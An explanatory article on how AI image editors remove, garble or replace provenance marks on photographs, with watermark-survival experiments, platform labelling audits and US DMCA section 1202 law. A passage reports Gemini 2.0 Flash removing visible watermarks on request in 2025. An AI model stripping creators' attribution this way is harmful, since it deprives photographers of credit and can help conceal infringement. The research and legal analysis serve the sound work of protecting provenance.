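# When AI Systems Strip or Replace Provenance Information on Images They Edit

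## Marks that say where an image came from, and how an AI edit affects them

Provenance information is any mark or data that identifies who made an image, who owns it, or how someone made or edited it. Photographers and picture agencies have long put their names on their work, and later added text inside the image file. Camera makers and AI companies now add signed records and hidden signals. AI image editors, programs that change a picture in response to a written instruction, can delete this information, garble it or replace it with their own. In the United States, section 1202 of the copyright code forbids some removals and falsifications of "copyright management information" (CMI), if the person responsible had the required knowledge and intent. Whether an edit could violate that rule depends a good deal on technical details, especially where the mark was and which step of the edit destroyed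 it.

Suppose a photographer saves a picture of a harbour at dusk as a JPEG. Her name appears in small white letters in the lower right corner. The file also contains her name and a copyright notice as text fields, a Content Credential that her software signed, and an invisible watermark. Someone else uploads the picture to an AI editor and asks it to brighten the scene and extend the background to the right.

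### Four marks on one photograph

The name in the corner is a visible mark. It is made of pixels like the rest of the picture, so anyone who sees the image can read it, and it survives a screenshot or a change of file format. But anyone can crop it off or paint over it.

The text fields are embedded metadata, and most follow a standard from the IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry. According to IPTC's *About the Standard*, the group published a set of properties for exchanging news in 1990, and a few years later Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, began writing some of them into a header section of image files. Today the fields are stored as structured text alongside the pixel data. *IPTC Photo Metadata*, a summary by the metadata standards group Dublin Core, lists fields for the creator, copyright notice, credit line, usage terms, location and people in the picture. Photo software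 displays the fields in a panel, but casual viewers never see them. Anyone with the same software can rewrite them, and the file keeps no reliable trace of the change.

Content Credentials address that weakness. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of more than 300 organisations and individuals, writes the standard. C2PA (2025) describes a credential as a set of statements about the image, a "claim" that ties those statements to a signer, and a digital signature. Every credential must contain a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding, which is usually a cryptographic hash, a short value that software computes from the file's bytes and that changes if any of those bytes change. The credential is normally stored inside the file, but it can also be stored alongside the file or on a server. Any program that implements the standard can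 read the credential and check its signature, using the same kind of certificate that secure websites use. A successful check shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but C2PA states that it does not show whether the statements are true.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixel values that software can detect and people cannot see. Meta's Pixel Seal, which Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used for their experiments in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, carries 256 bits, enough for about 32 letters. Because space is so limited, designers tend to store a code in the watermark and keep the details elsewhere. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes a scheme in which the watermark contains a short identifier and a pointer to where the signed record is kept. Reading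 a watermark requires a matching detector. OpenAI runs a public page that checks uploads for SynthID, the watermark that Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI now uses. The page checks only for signals associated with OpenAI's tools, so it would not detect the photographer's watermark in the harbour photograph.

Copyright law protects attribution because people can use a name and a notice to find out whom to ask, and perhaps pay, before using a picture. People also remove this data for good reasons, since the same fields can reveal where a family lives or whom a reporter photographed in confidence.

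### What happens during the edit

The editor first decodes the file, unpacking the compressed JPEG into a grid of colour values, which is all the model needs. The text fields and the credential are stored elsewhere in the file, and they are lost unless a developer has written code to carry them over. In a forum post titled *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user reported uploading a PNG with a valid credential and finding that the copy available inside the chat held only a header, the pixel data and an end marker. This is one user's observation, and OpenAI's systems may have read the credential before making the copy.

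The model then turns the pixels into its own internal form. Many editors are diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. They usually work on a compressed version of the image called a latent. To edit a photograph, they typically add heavy random noise to it, then remove the noise while steering the result towards the instruction. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) describes the output as a re-synthesised image rather than a processed version of the input.

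Ordinary and diffusion editors work differently even on a request as modest as "brighten this". An ordinary brightness slider raises each pixel value and leaves the shapes of the letters in the corner unchanged. A diffusion editor generates a new, brighter picture of the harbour that closely resembles the old one. The watermark's faint pattern has no bearing on what a harbour looks like, so nothing in the process favours keeping it. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) stresses that the watermark's loss is an unintended side effect of the editor's objective, which is to follow the instruction and keep the picture realistic.

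Tools differ in how much of the picture the model repaints. This matters in court because some judges have required an output identical to the original work before they would accept a claim that someone removed its CMI. Many editors accept a mask, a second image that marks the area to change. Hugging Face's *Inpainting*, the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that the model fills in the white area of the mask and keeps the black one. On that description, extending the harbour to the right adds a new strip and leaves the old photograph unchanged, including the name and watermark.

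AI editors have often redrawn the parts of an image they were meant to keep, trying to match the original closely. One cause is that editing can happen in a compressed form of the image, made up of latent values. Each latent value reflects the wider picture as well as its own spot, so blending old and new latents along the edge of a mask is not the same as blending pixels. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* traces seams, halos and colour shifts to this shortcut. Some models also treated the mask only as rough guidance. In the forum thread *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a reply about OpenAI's older model gpt-image-1 quotes the company's guide, which warned that the model might not follow the mask's exact shape. The reply adds that the model regenerates the whole image. According to *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, OpenAI's support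 staff called this a known limitation and said that the earlier DALL·E 2 handled masks as expected.

Those threads concern a model that OpenAI has since replaced, but the caution still applies. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, which covers the current generation, advises users who need part of an image to stay pixel-identical to composite the approved edit into the original, so that the old pixels replace the model's version of that part. A PyImageSearch tutorial does this with an overlay function that restores the original pixels outside the mask. Without this step, the whole output may be new, including the parts that look the same, so two versions of the harbour could look alike on a screen but share almost no pixel values.

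In the last step, saving, the editor compresses the finished pixels into a new file with a new header, and the tool may add its own marks. OpenAI says that images from ChatGPT and its API carry both a Content Credential and a SynthID watermark. SynthID, Google's watermark, suits this step because the method described in *SynthID-Image* (2025) works on finished images from any model.

### What can become of a mark

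The photographer's marks can meet four different fates along the way, and a single edit can produce several of them at once.

An AI edit can silently remove these marks even when nobody asks it to. The text fields disappear because no code copied them, and the watermark disappears because the model repainted the pixels that carried it. The output looks like a file that never had any marks, so it is hard for the photographer to show later what happened and at which step.

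Users can also explicitly ask the tool to remove a mark, such as a name in the corner, and the model does this the same way it removes any other object. OpenAI's prompting guide includes an example that removes a flower from a man's hand and changes nothing else. The guide also advises users to state exclusions such as unwanted text, logos or watermarks, and several of its sample prompts do so to stop the model from adding any. But if a photograph already has a name in the corner, "no watermarks" can lead the model to delete it, even if the user didn't intend that.

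Substitution occurs when the photographer's marks disappear and the tool's own take their place. The new mark may be accurate. A SynthID signal is evidence that an OpenAI tool probably processed the picture, but OpenAI warns that it does not establish who authored or owns the content, or whether the model was editing an image a user had uploaded. Still, a person who checked the edited harbour picture would find only OpenAI's name.

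Garbled and invented marks come from the model's training. Image models learn from enormous collections of pictures, some of which have an agency's name printed across them. A model can learn such lettering as part of how a certain kind of photograph looks, and may then add something similar to a picture that never had it. Getty Images' litigation against Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, concerns distorted versions of Getty's watermark. A model can also garble a genuine name when redrawing it. Small lettering is a weak point, and the prompting guide recommends checking its spelling and legibility and comparing higher quality settings. A misspelled name in the corner of the harbour picture is arguably worse than a missing one, because it points the reader to the wrong person.

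### How a Content Credential records an edit

An editor that supports Content Credentials should handle the photograph differently from the moment it opens the file. It checks the photographer's credential, records the result of that check, and enters the old image in a new credential as a "parent", meaning a direct predecessor. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) sets out the sequence:

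- The new credential begins with an action named "opened", which points to the parent image.
- One or more further actions follow, such as "edited", with the time, the name of the software and a code that shows whether AI contributed.
- Where the tool knows which area it changed, it can add the coordinates. In one worked example, a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels marks the spot where AI took a tree out of the background.
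- The tool binds the credential to the new file with a fresh hash and signs it.

For the harbour photo, the brightening would cover the whole frame and the extension would cover the strip on the right. The photographer's hash no longer matches the edited file, but it doesn't have to, because the new credential refers back to hers. Ordinary retouching works the same way. In an example from C2PA's implementation guidance, a newspaper's media desk crops a photojournalist's picture and adds a vignette, and the new credential lists both operations and points to the original photo.

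All of this assumes that the tool classifies the job as an edit. The standard distinguishes a parent from an "input", such as a picture used as a style reference, and the credential for a newly generated image begins with "created" instead of "opened". AI services do not always separate editing from generation clearly. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation, the same function edits existing images and generates new ones from reference images, and in conversational use the model can choose between generating and editing. A harbour image that the model has entirely repainted could plausibly be recorded as either "opened" or "created". This resembles the argument in court over whether such an output is an altered copy or a new picture.

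The link back to the photographer is also easy to break. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the hash covers the file's bytes, so any recompression or format conversion invalidates it, even when the picture looks unchanged. Many platforms drop the credential altogether. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads and downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as ways a credential can be lost. If the harbour photograph lost its credential this way before it reached the AI editor, the editor has no earlier credential to refer to. The standard allows the tool to list the source image without a credential. Checking software then notes the image's provenance as unknown but doesn't treat the gap as an error, so the edited file can pass every check without any record of the photographer.

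A signer can also leave information out. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with a Stable Diffusion model, added watermarks that identified them as AI-made, and signed them with credentials that recorded only an edit in a generic photo program. The signatures were valid, but the watermarks contradicted the credentials. The credentials were misleading only in the action they recorded, the program they named, and the omission of the code for AI origin, which the specification did not require. The newer C2PA paper states that the record of an AI edit "shall" include that code, but it describes itself as guidance and gives the specification precedence. However, the researchers signed with a certificate they had made themselves, so a checker that accepts only signers on C2PA's trust list would have flagged it.

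The C2PA standard offers a way to recover lost credentials. If the photographer has stored a copy of her credential in an online database, software can find it through the image's invisible watermark or through a fingerprint computed from how the picture looks. This works reasonably well when a platform only strips metadata, since watermarks generally survive recompression. A generative edit, however, may remove the watermark as well as the credential, because it repaints the image. Software must then rely on the fingerprint, which finds only near matches, and C2PA recommends that a person review them.

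## Tests of what AI editors and online platforms do to these marks

How often an AI edit destroys a mark depends on the mark and the editor. In laboratory experiments, researchers test what can happen with particular models and watermarks by marking a set of pictures, running them through an editor and counting the marks that software can still read. Journalists and academics also audit public services by uploading files and recording what happens to them, though the results cover only the days of the audit. Neither method shows what a company knew about the losses or whether it wanted them.

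### Invisible watermarks after an AI edit

*Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the harbour example. The team used the editor FLUX.1 Kontext and three invisible watermarks, VINE, TrustMark and SleeperMark. VINE and TrustMark hide 100 bits in an existing photograph, and SleeperMark hides 48 bits in pictures that a model generates. After each edit, the team read the bits back and compared them with the original message. About half the bits of an unmarked picture will match by chance, so the team counted a 100-bit mark as detected only if at least 63 bits matched, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

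Detectors could still read all three marks after ordinary JPEG compression or blurring. After FLUX.1 Kontext had edited the pictures, they detected only 16% to 24% of the marks in pictures of bedrooms, 34% to 42% in pictures of churches, and 61% to 75% in everyday photographs. The everyday set included lighter requests, such as adding a butterfly, while the bedroom and church instructions changed the type of scene. Each combination was tested on only 30 marked pictures, with two edits of each, but the drop is too large to be explained by sample size. When the pictures were edited with DiffusionCLIP, an older model that has to be retrained for each kind of change, 95% to 100% of the same marks survived.

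Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, got much higher survival rates with a different family of watermarks. Most of the eight methods they tested hide the mark in the random noise an image model starts from, so the mark helps shape the whole picture. They tested each method with five editors at four strengths, using 100 picture descriptions and five kinds of edit. At the main settings, detectors found seven of the eight marks in 98.6% to 100% of the edited pictures, and the eighth, a 2023 method called Tree-Ring, in 63% to 80%. In a separate run of five successive edits, detection of Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6%, while five other methods stayed at 100%.

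These methods mainly suit companies that want to mark their own models' output. The harbour photographer could use ZoDiac, which adds a similar mark to an existing picture and was among the seven that survived. But when Lee and Cho added further processing after the edit, such as compression or blurring, average detection of ZoDiac fell to between 82% and 91%. A picture that someone edits and then posts online would probably go through such processing too.

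Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Prompt Is Enough*, tested six commercial editors, three from OpenAI and three from Google. They put three published watermarks on a set of 100 photographs, collected 1,800 outputs, and measured the share of watermark bits that a decoder misread, where 50% is no better than guessing. The average error was 48% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and 41% for GPT Image 2. Google's models preserved more of the marks, with average errors of 33% for Nano Banana and 27% for Nano Banana 2. At both companies, the newer models reproduced the photographs more faithfully and preserved more of the marks. After editing by Nano Banana 2, one watermark had only 12% of its bits misread, probably few enough for a detector to recognise it, but another did badly with all six models.

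In a smaller check with one watermark and two of the models, the loss did not depend on whether the request mentioned hidden marks. Yang and colleagues add that the output may also carry the editing company's own Content Credential. They did not test GPT-Image-2.6, OpenAI's current model, which should keep more than its predecessors did if the trend has continued.

An editor's own invisible watermark may further damage the photographer's. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 watermarking methods and tested the effect of adding a second watermark on top of the first. Some methods that withstood ordinary distortions well were highly vulnerable to this. The test did not include AI editors, but many editors add their own watermark when they save a file, which could damage the photographer's mark even in areas the model left alone.

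None of the three editing experiments included SynthID. *SynthID-Image* reports test results for one variant of it, but those results come from SynthID's developer, Google DeepMind.

The measured survival rate of a watermark also depends on how researchers score the edit. Li, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance*, point out that common tests for locating tampering paste the edited area back into the marked original, so the rest of the watermark survives automatically. This is a fair test of tools that composite their edits into the old picture, but it is misleading for tools that return the model's whole output, in which Li and colleagues found that essentially every part of the picture changes.

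### Requests to take off a visible watermark

There is less evidence on whether AI editors refuse to remove watermarks, and it is older. In March 2025 users of X posted examples of Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental Google model, removing watermarks from pictures. TechRadar reported that the version in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, seemed to lack the guardrails of the full Gemini app. According to eWeek's *Google's Newest AI Model Can Remove Watermarks from Photos*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did not allow watermark removal. Google responded that using its AI tools to infringe copyright violates its terms of service, in a statement eWeek quotes from TechCrunch.

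Reporters who tried removing watermarks with Gemini 2.0 Flash had mixed results. In Tom's Hardware's *Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is reportedly capable of removing watermarks*, the removal failed on several pictures. When Xataka On added a watermark to a photograph of a girl and asked the model to remove it, the model altered the girl and left the watermark in place. Google may also have changed the model's behaviour within days. Android Central's *Looks like Gemini Flash 2.0 lets you remove watermarks from pictures* (2025) suggests that Google might have blocked such requests, citing a user who wrote on 17 March that Gemini had refused one.

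These were a handful of informal trials, and nobody counted how many requests succeeded, so they can't give a refusal rate. They are also weak evidence about the models that Google and OpenAI offer now. They show that a general-purpose editor could sometimes remove a visible watermark on request, and the refusals by other companies' models show that a developer could build a tool to turn such requests down. The difference between AI Studio and the Gemini app suggests that whether a request succeeded could depend on which of a company's products the user had opened, so we can learn little about one product by testing another.

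In August 2026, Google began letting Gemini users turn off the visible watermark on AI-made images, videos and music, as Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026) describes. The SynthID signal and the C2PA data stay in the file. Bonk's *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (2026) also reports that SynthID remains. The setting applies to the label Google puts on its own output and does not show how Gemini handles a photographer's name.

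### What platforms read, keep and discard

In most audits of online platforms, auditors have uploaded AI-made files that carry machine-readable marks and checked whether the platform labels them as AI-made. A label is evidence that the platform detected something, but a missing label is harder to interpret because the platform may have lost the mark, failed to look for it, or read it and done nothing.

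Platforms did poorly in early tests. *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video to eight major platforms, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a warning, which it put in the video's description. In October 2025 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published an audit of 516 posts on five platforms and found that all five repeatedly failed to label AI content.

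Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Results still varied with the tool that made the file, the device that uploaded it and the platform that received it. Some failures began with the tools, since Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from meta.ai. According to IPTC, Meta instead marked them with a field from IPTC's metadata standard. Instagram recognised some of those pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

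Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used a wider range of tools. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms and looked for labels 24 hours later. Fifteen of the files carried detectable provenance signals. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
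|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| X | – | 7 of 17 |

Differences between the samples may account for part of Instagram's rise from 14% to 82%, since the two audits used different tools and the later one had far fewer files. Ordinary posts did worse than the controlled uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues also had annotators judge 500 public posts by eye. Only a third of the posts the annotators classed as deepfakes on politically or socially sensitive topics carried a label from the platform.

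They then tested retention by downloading their uploads and checking the files again. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read, which include SynthID. This is some independent evidence that SynthID survives the processing a platform applies to an upload, though that processing is much gentler than an AI edit. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files, both as metadata and as a Content Credential, in effect replacing any credential from another company that a file arrived with.

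A surviving mark is also of little use to someone who cannot read it. Indicator reported in August 2026 that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

These audits have a gap that matters for photographers, because they used AI-made test files and looked for signs of AI origin. None of them tested whether a creator's name and copyright notice in a photograph's text fields survived uploading. The platforms probably discard these fields along with the rest, but the audits did not measure this. The auditors also did not put a signed photograph through an AI editor, so there is little evidence about editors beyond individual observations such as the forum report about ChatGPT.

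### Whether editors could keep the marks

Wu and colleagues tested whether a better detector could find the watermarks that FLUX.1 Kontext had apparently erased. They retrained two of the detectors on up to 3,200 edited pictures, but the detection rate on new bedroom pictures stayed between 15% and 23%, close to where it had started. The edit probably destroys the information, so that no later software can recover it. If so, a better detector won't help the photographer, and any protection has to happen inside the editing service.

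The team then gave FLUX.1 Kontext extra training that penalised edits whose watermark the detector could not read and edits that strayed from what the original model would have produced. The adapted version, called SafeMark, left 97.8% to 100% of the watermarks detectable, compared with 16% to 75% before. An editor could also pass this test by stamping the same message on every image, so the team ran two checks. When the input had no watermark, the detector reported one in at most 1.1% of cases. When the input carried a new random message, the output reproduced 92% to 99% of its bits correctly. Most of SafeMark's edits looked almost identical to the original model's, although some lost fine texture such as brush strokes and streaks of rain.

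This is the best evidence that an AI editor can repaint a picture and keep an invisible watermark, but it covers only watermarks the developer knows about. The training requires a working detector, and Wu and colleagues used 50 training pictures for each combination of watermark and picture type. If the company behind the harbour photographer's watermark kept its detector private, the editing service could not train for it. Services would have to choose which watermarks to support, presumably the common ones. Only the company that controls a closed model could train it this way.

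Publishers who edit their own pictures can take the easier option of losing the old watermark and adding a new one. Li and colleagues built a system that does this each time a publisher approves a revision. The new watermark records which parts of the picture changed at which revision, and a separate online record shows which version is current. They followed 480 picture histories through four releases each, keeping the AI editors' complete outputs. The system distinguished current versions from outdated ones with 99.67% accuracy and detected 94% of edits the publisher had not approved. It would suit a newspaper's picture desk. It could also help the photographer flag a stranger's unapproved edit if enough of the old watermark survived, but the stranger's editor would not add a new one for her.

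When no watermark survives, software has to identify a picture by its appearance. *ScopeBind* (2026) reports that general image-matching models remain useful for this as long as the scene is still recognisable. But matching alone cannot tell a watermarked release from the unmarked original, so a photographer cannot use it alone to show that the copy someone edited had a watermark.

Text fields and Content Credentials pose none of these difficulties, since an editor can copy the fields to the new file and list the old credential as a parent. TikTok already attaches metadata and a signed credential to downloads. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and only need the will to do it. Quinn has an interest in the matter because IPTC promotes metadata standards, but his technical point seems right. A service could also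 protect privacy without deleting every field, for example by removing the location where the harbour picture was taken and keeping the photographer's name.

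## What copyright law forbids: removing, altering or falsifying attribution

United States copyright law has no general rule requiring an AI editor to copy the harbour photographer's name into the new file, though the editor could easily do so. Section 1202 forbids only certain acts involving copyright management information (CMI), and only when the person has a particular state of mind. Congress enacted the section in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and for years few people sued under it. Crusey, in *Section 1202(b) and AI* (2025), found court opinions in only 196 suits over removed CMI before 2015, but at least 330 opinions between 2020 and 2024. Many of the newest suits accuse AI companies of stripping CMI from works they used to train their models, so courts have had fewer chances to consider editing.

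### Five forbidden acts and the states of mind they require

The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, covers false information in subsection (a) and removal in subsection (b). Under subsection (a), nobody may provide or distribute false CMI in order to help or hide infringement. An example is a person who puts his own name on the harbour photograph and licenses it to a magazine, even if the picture carried no name before.

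Subsection (b) covers genuine CMI that someone has removed or altered. It applies to the person who removed or altered it and to anyone who later distributes the altered CMI or the work itself. Acts that the copyright owner or the law has authorised are exempt, so the photographer has no claim against a newspaper that she allowed to crop out her name.

Each act is unlawful only if the defendant had two states of mind, one relating to the CMI and the other to infringement. Lawyers call this double scienter. In the table, "aid" stands for the statute's phrase "induce, enable, facilitate".

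| Provision | Act | State of mind about the CMI | State of mind about infringement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1202(a)(1) | Providing false CMI | Knows it is false | Intends to aid or conceal infringement |
| 1202(a)(2) | Distributing false CMI, or importing it for distribution | Knows it is false | Intends to aid or conceal infringement |
| 1202(b)(1) | Removing or altering CMI | Acts intentionally | Knows, or in a civil case has reasonable grounds to know, that this will aid or conceal infringement |
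| 1202(b)(2) | Distributing CMI after its removal or alteration | Knows that someone removed or altered it without authority | Knows, or in a civil case has reasonable grounds to know, that this will aid or conceal infringement |
| 1202(b)(3) | Distributing or publicly performing works after the removal or alteration of their CMI | Knows that someone removed or altered it without authority | Knows, or in a civil case has reasonable grounds to know, that this will aid or conceal infringement |

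To win under subsection (a), the photographer must prove that the defendant intended to aid or conceal infringement. Under subsection (b), she can also win a civil case if the defendant had reasonable grounds to know that removing her name would aid or conceal infringement. The printed code puts the reasonable-grounds wording on a separate line after the three numbered paragraphs, so it applies to all three. It relaxes only the requirement about infringement. Even in a civil case, the remover must act intentionally, and a distributor must actually know that the CMI has been removed.

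Suppose a user tells the editor to erase the name in the corner and then sells prints of the harbour. He removed the name on purpose, and he almost certainly knows that its absence hides the infringement. Another user asks only for a brighter sky, and the software also drops the text fields. She did not remove them intentionally, and she does not know they are gone when she posts the picture. The company behind the editor is a less clear case, because it may know that its software discards text fields but know nothing about this photograph. Courts ruled on similar facts before AI editors existed.

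If the model misspells the photographer's name while redrawing it, she could claim either that someone altered her CMI or that the picture now carries false CMI. She would probably choose the first because the mental test is easier to meet. If the model adds a picture agency's name to an image that never had one, nobody has removed anything, so the agency has to rely on subsection (a) and prove intent.

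### What counts as copyright management information

Section 1202(c) defines CMI by a list. For a photograph, the relevant items are:

- the title and other information that identifies the work
- the name of the author or copyright owner, and other information that identifies them, including what appears in a copyright notice
- the terms and conditions for using the work
- numbers or symbols that refer to any of this information, and links to it

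The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, can add other kinds of information to the definition by regulation. The information must be conveyed in connection with copies or displays of the work. The definition excludes personal information about the work's users.

The section began as a draft in the White Paper, a 1995 report by a Clinton administration task force. The report compared CMI to "a kind of license plate for a work on the information superhighway". In December 1996, the members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty, whose Article 12 requires countries to provide remedies against people who remove or alter "electronic rights management information", or who distribute works after someone has done so. Article 12 has the same two mental elements as section 1202(b), including the "reasonable grounds to know" standard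 for civil cases. It has no counterpart to the false-information claim in section 1202(a), and Congress left the word "electronic" out of its definition of CMI.

Judges later disagreed about how much weight to give this history. In *IQ Group* (2006), a District of New Jersey case, a firm had emailed advertisements for insurance companies, each with the firm's logo and a link to its legal notices. A competitor took over the work, deleted the logo and link, and sent out the same advertisements. The court conceded that the definition was broad if read literally. But it found that the White Paper's draft definition was meant for automated systems that track and license works over computer networks, and that Congress had adopted it without significant change. The court therefore held that information counts as CMI only if it works as a component of such a system. It reasoned that the logo and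 link only informed people, who would then make their own decisions about copyright. It added that protecting logos under section 1202 would blur the line between copyright and trademark law.

In *Textile Secrets International, Inc. v. Ya-Ya Brand Inc* (2007), a fabric company had printed its name and the copyright symbol along the edge of a cloth with a peacock-feather design and attached a tag. The Central District of California followed the New Jersey reasoning and held that section 1202 did not cover removals with no connection to the internet, electronic commerce or some technological process. Earlier that year, a federal court in Pennsylvania had read the section more broadly in a case about a woman's photograph of the crash of United Flight 93 on 11 September 2001. She alleged that an Associated Press photographer took a picture of her print and cropped out her title and copyright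 notice. The court treated the title and notice as CMI, partly because she had used computer software to print them.

In *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group LLC* (2011), the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to consider the question, and it rejected the narrow reading. A magazine had printed Peter Murphy's photograph of two radio hosts, with his name in small type in the inner margin. Someone at the hosts' station scanned the picture without the name and put it on two websites. The station also invited visitors to alter the picture with photo software and posted 26 of the results.

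The station argued that a printed credit was not part of any automated system. The judges answered that the phrase "automated copyright protection or management system" appears nowhere in the DMCA and has no clear definition. They would set aside the statute's plain wording only for an "extraordinary showing" that Congress meant something else. They found that the legislative history was consistent with the station's reading but did not contradict Murphy's. They also pointed out that the treaty defines "rights management information" generally but protects only the electronic kind, so Congress was free to protect more than the treaty required.

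The textual argument seems stronger. The Senate committee's report on the DMCA states that CMI "need not be in digital form", which is hard to reconcile with a requirement that a computer system use it. The Third Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but courts elsewhere have mostly agreed. The judges did not decide whether the station had "removed" the name by scanning the picture without it, or whether the station had the required knowledge. They also did not address the trademark argument from the earlier New Jersey case, which a defendant might still raise about a mark that is purely a logo.

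The station had warned that a broad definition would catch people who make fair use of a work, meaning unlicensed use that copyright law permits for purposes such as criticism or news reporting. The Third Circuit thought this unlikely, because such people would not expect their removal of CMI to aid an infringement. Trial courts have since disagreed about how far fair use protects against removal claims. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) contrasts two rulings. In 2025, a California federal court ruled for Meta, holding that fair use rules out a removal claim. In 2015, after Murphy's case returned to the trial court, the New Jersey judge reasoned that a defendant whose own use was fair could still have intended to help someone else infringe. Under that reasoning, a magazine critic who used an AI editor to clean up a photograph before discussing it would be exposed to a removal claim, at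 least if the cleaned copy was likely to spread.

### Testing the harbour photograph's four marks

The photographer's name in the corner of the picture is copyright management information (CMI), since it names the author and appears on every copy. Under the older, narrow reading, it probably would not have qualified, because people read it and no automated system depends on it.

Most of her embedded metadata also fits. The creator field names the author, the copyright notice identifies the owner, and the usage terms are conditions for using the work. The place where she took the picture is less likely to fit, because it might help to identify the photograph but doesn't by itself identify the author or owner. A service that deletes location data for privacy but keeps the creator's name is therefore fairly safe legally.

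Only some parts of a Content Credential count as copyright management information (CMI). The photographer's name and copyright notice are CMI in a signed record, just as they are in a text field. If the file holds only a link to a record on a server, the link should count too, as long as the record names her. The list of actions, the name of the editing program and the code for AI involvement do not qualify, because they describe how someone made the picture. The signer's identity would not usually qualify either, because the signer is often a software company or camera maker with no copyright in the photograph. If the credential names the customer who used the editing program, that part may fall under the exclusion for users' personal information.

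Her invisible watermark is CMI if it carries her name or a code that leads to her record. The District of New Jersey noted that a House committee report on the DMCA gave a "digital watermark" as an example of CMI, so even the narrow reading could cover this kind of mark. A random pattern that only lets software detect that a watermark is present would be much harder to fit into the definition, because a code has to refer to the kind of information the definition covers.

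The same reasoning suggests that much of the newer provenance information falls outside section 1202. A SynthID signal, for example, can link a picture to an AI tool from Google or OpenAI, but not to an author, an owner or terms of use. A lawyer could argue that the signal is "other information identifying the work", but that seems a stretch, since the same signal appears in a huge number of unrelated pictures.

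A second obstacle is that a picture made entirely by an AI model generally has no copyright in the United States, so stripping its AI label does not help anyone infringe a copyright in it. The Senate report on the DMCA, which the Central District of California quotes, states that section 1202 does not protect information outside its definition of copyright management information, although other laws, such as those on unfair trade, might.

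### Damages and other remedies

Section 1203 lets any person "injured by a violation" sue in federal court. The plaintiff need not be the copyright owner, so a photographer who has sold her copyright might still have a claim. Courts have generally not required plaintiffs to register the copyright first, although the owner of an American work must do so before suing for infringement. Bersh adds that a plaintiff does not have to show that the material qualifies for copyright, which makes a removal claim easier to bring than an infringement claim.

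A successful plaintiff can choose either her actual losses plus any additional profits the defendant made from the violation, or statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Most photographers would probably choose statutory damages, because actual losses from a missing name are hard to prove.

If an online shop uses an AI editor to erase a photographer's name from 100 of her pictures, and the court counts one violation per picture, the award would range from $250,000 (100 × $2,500) to $2.5 million (100 × $25,000). If the shop did this within three years after losing an earlier case of the same kind, the court could triple the award, to as much as $7.5 million. The minimum for ordinary infringement is $750 per work, or $75,000 for the same pictures.

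Total damages depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Bersh mentions one court that added up damages for every view of an offending video, an approach commentators have criticised. If a court did the same for a single edited harbour photograph with 1,000 views, even the minimum award would be $2.5 million. The total could be much larger for an automatic editor that processes millions of pictures, and Crusey notes that the potential awards in some suits over AI training run to billions of dollars. These figures are what plaintiffs could ask for if they proved every element for every work, which is difficult.

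If a defendant proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking the law, the court may reduce or cancel the damages. The court must cancel them if the defendant is a nonprofit library, archive or educational institution, or a public broadcaster. This may help a defendant whose conduct meets the "reasonable grounds" test but who had a sensible reason to think it was lawful.

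Courts can also order a company to stop a practice and, in a final judgment, to change or destroy a product involved in the violation. An order requiring editing software to copy creator fields into its output might matter more to the photographer than damages. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. According to the U.S. Code, a first offence carries a fine of up to $500,000, up to five years in prison, or both, and those limits can double for a repeat offence.

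### No ban on removal tools

Section 1202 applies to people who falsify, remove or distribute. It does not forbid anyone to make or sell software that could do these things. Section 1201, its neighbour in the DMCA, does contain such a ban for tools that break digital locks, such as the encryption on a film. As the U.S. Code sets out, nobody may make, offer or provide a product or service if any one of these is true:

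- someone designed or produced it primarily to get around the lock
- it has only limited commercial use apart from getting around the lock
- the seller markets it for getting around the lock, or knowingly works with someone who does

A company that advertises a watermark remover therefore does not break section 1202 just by offering it. The photographer would have to show that the company itself removed her name, or that it is responsible for what its customer did.

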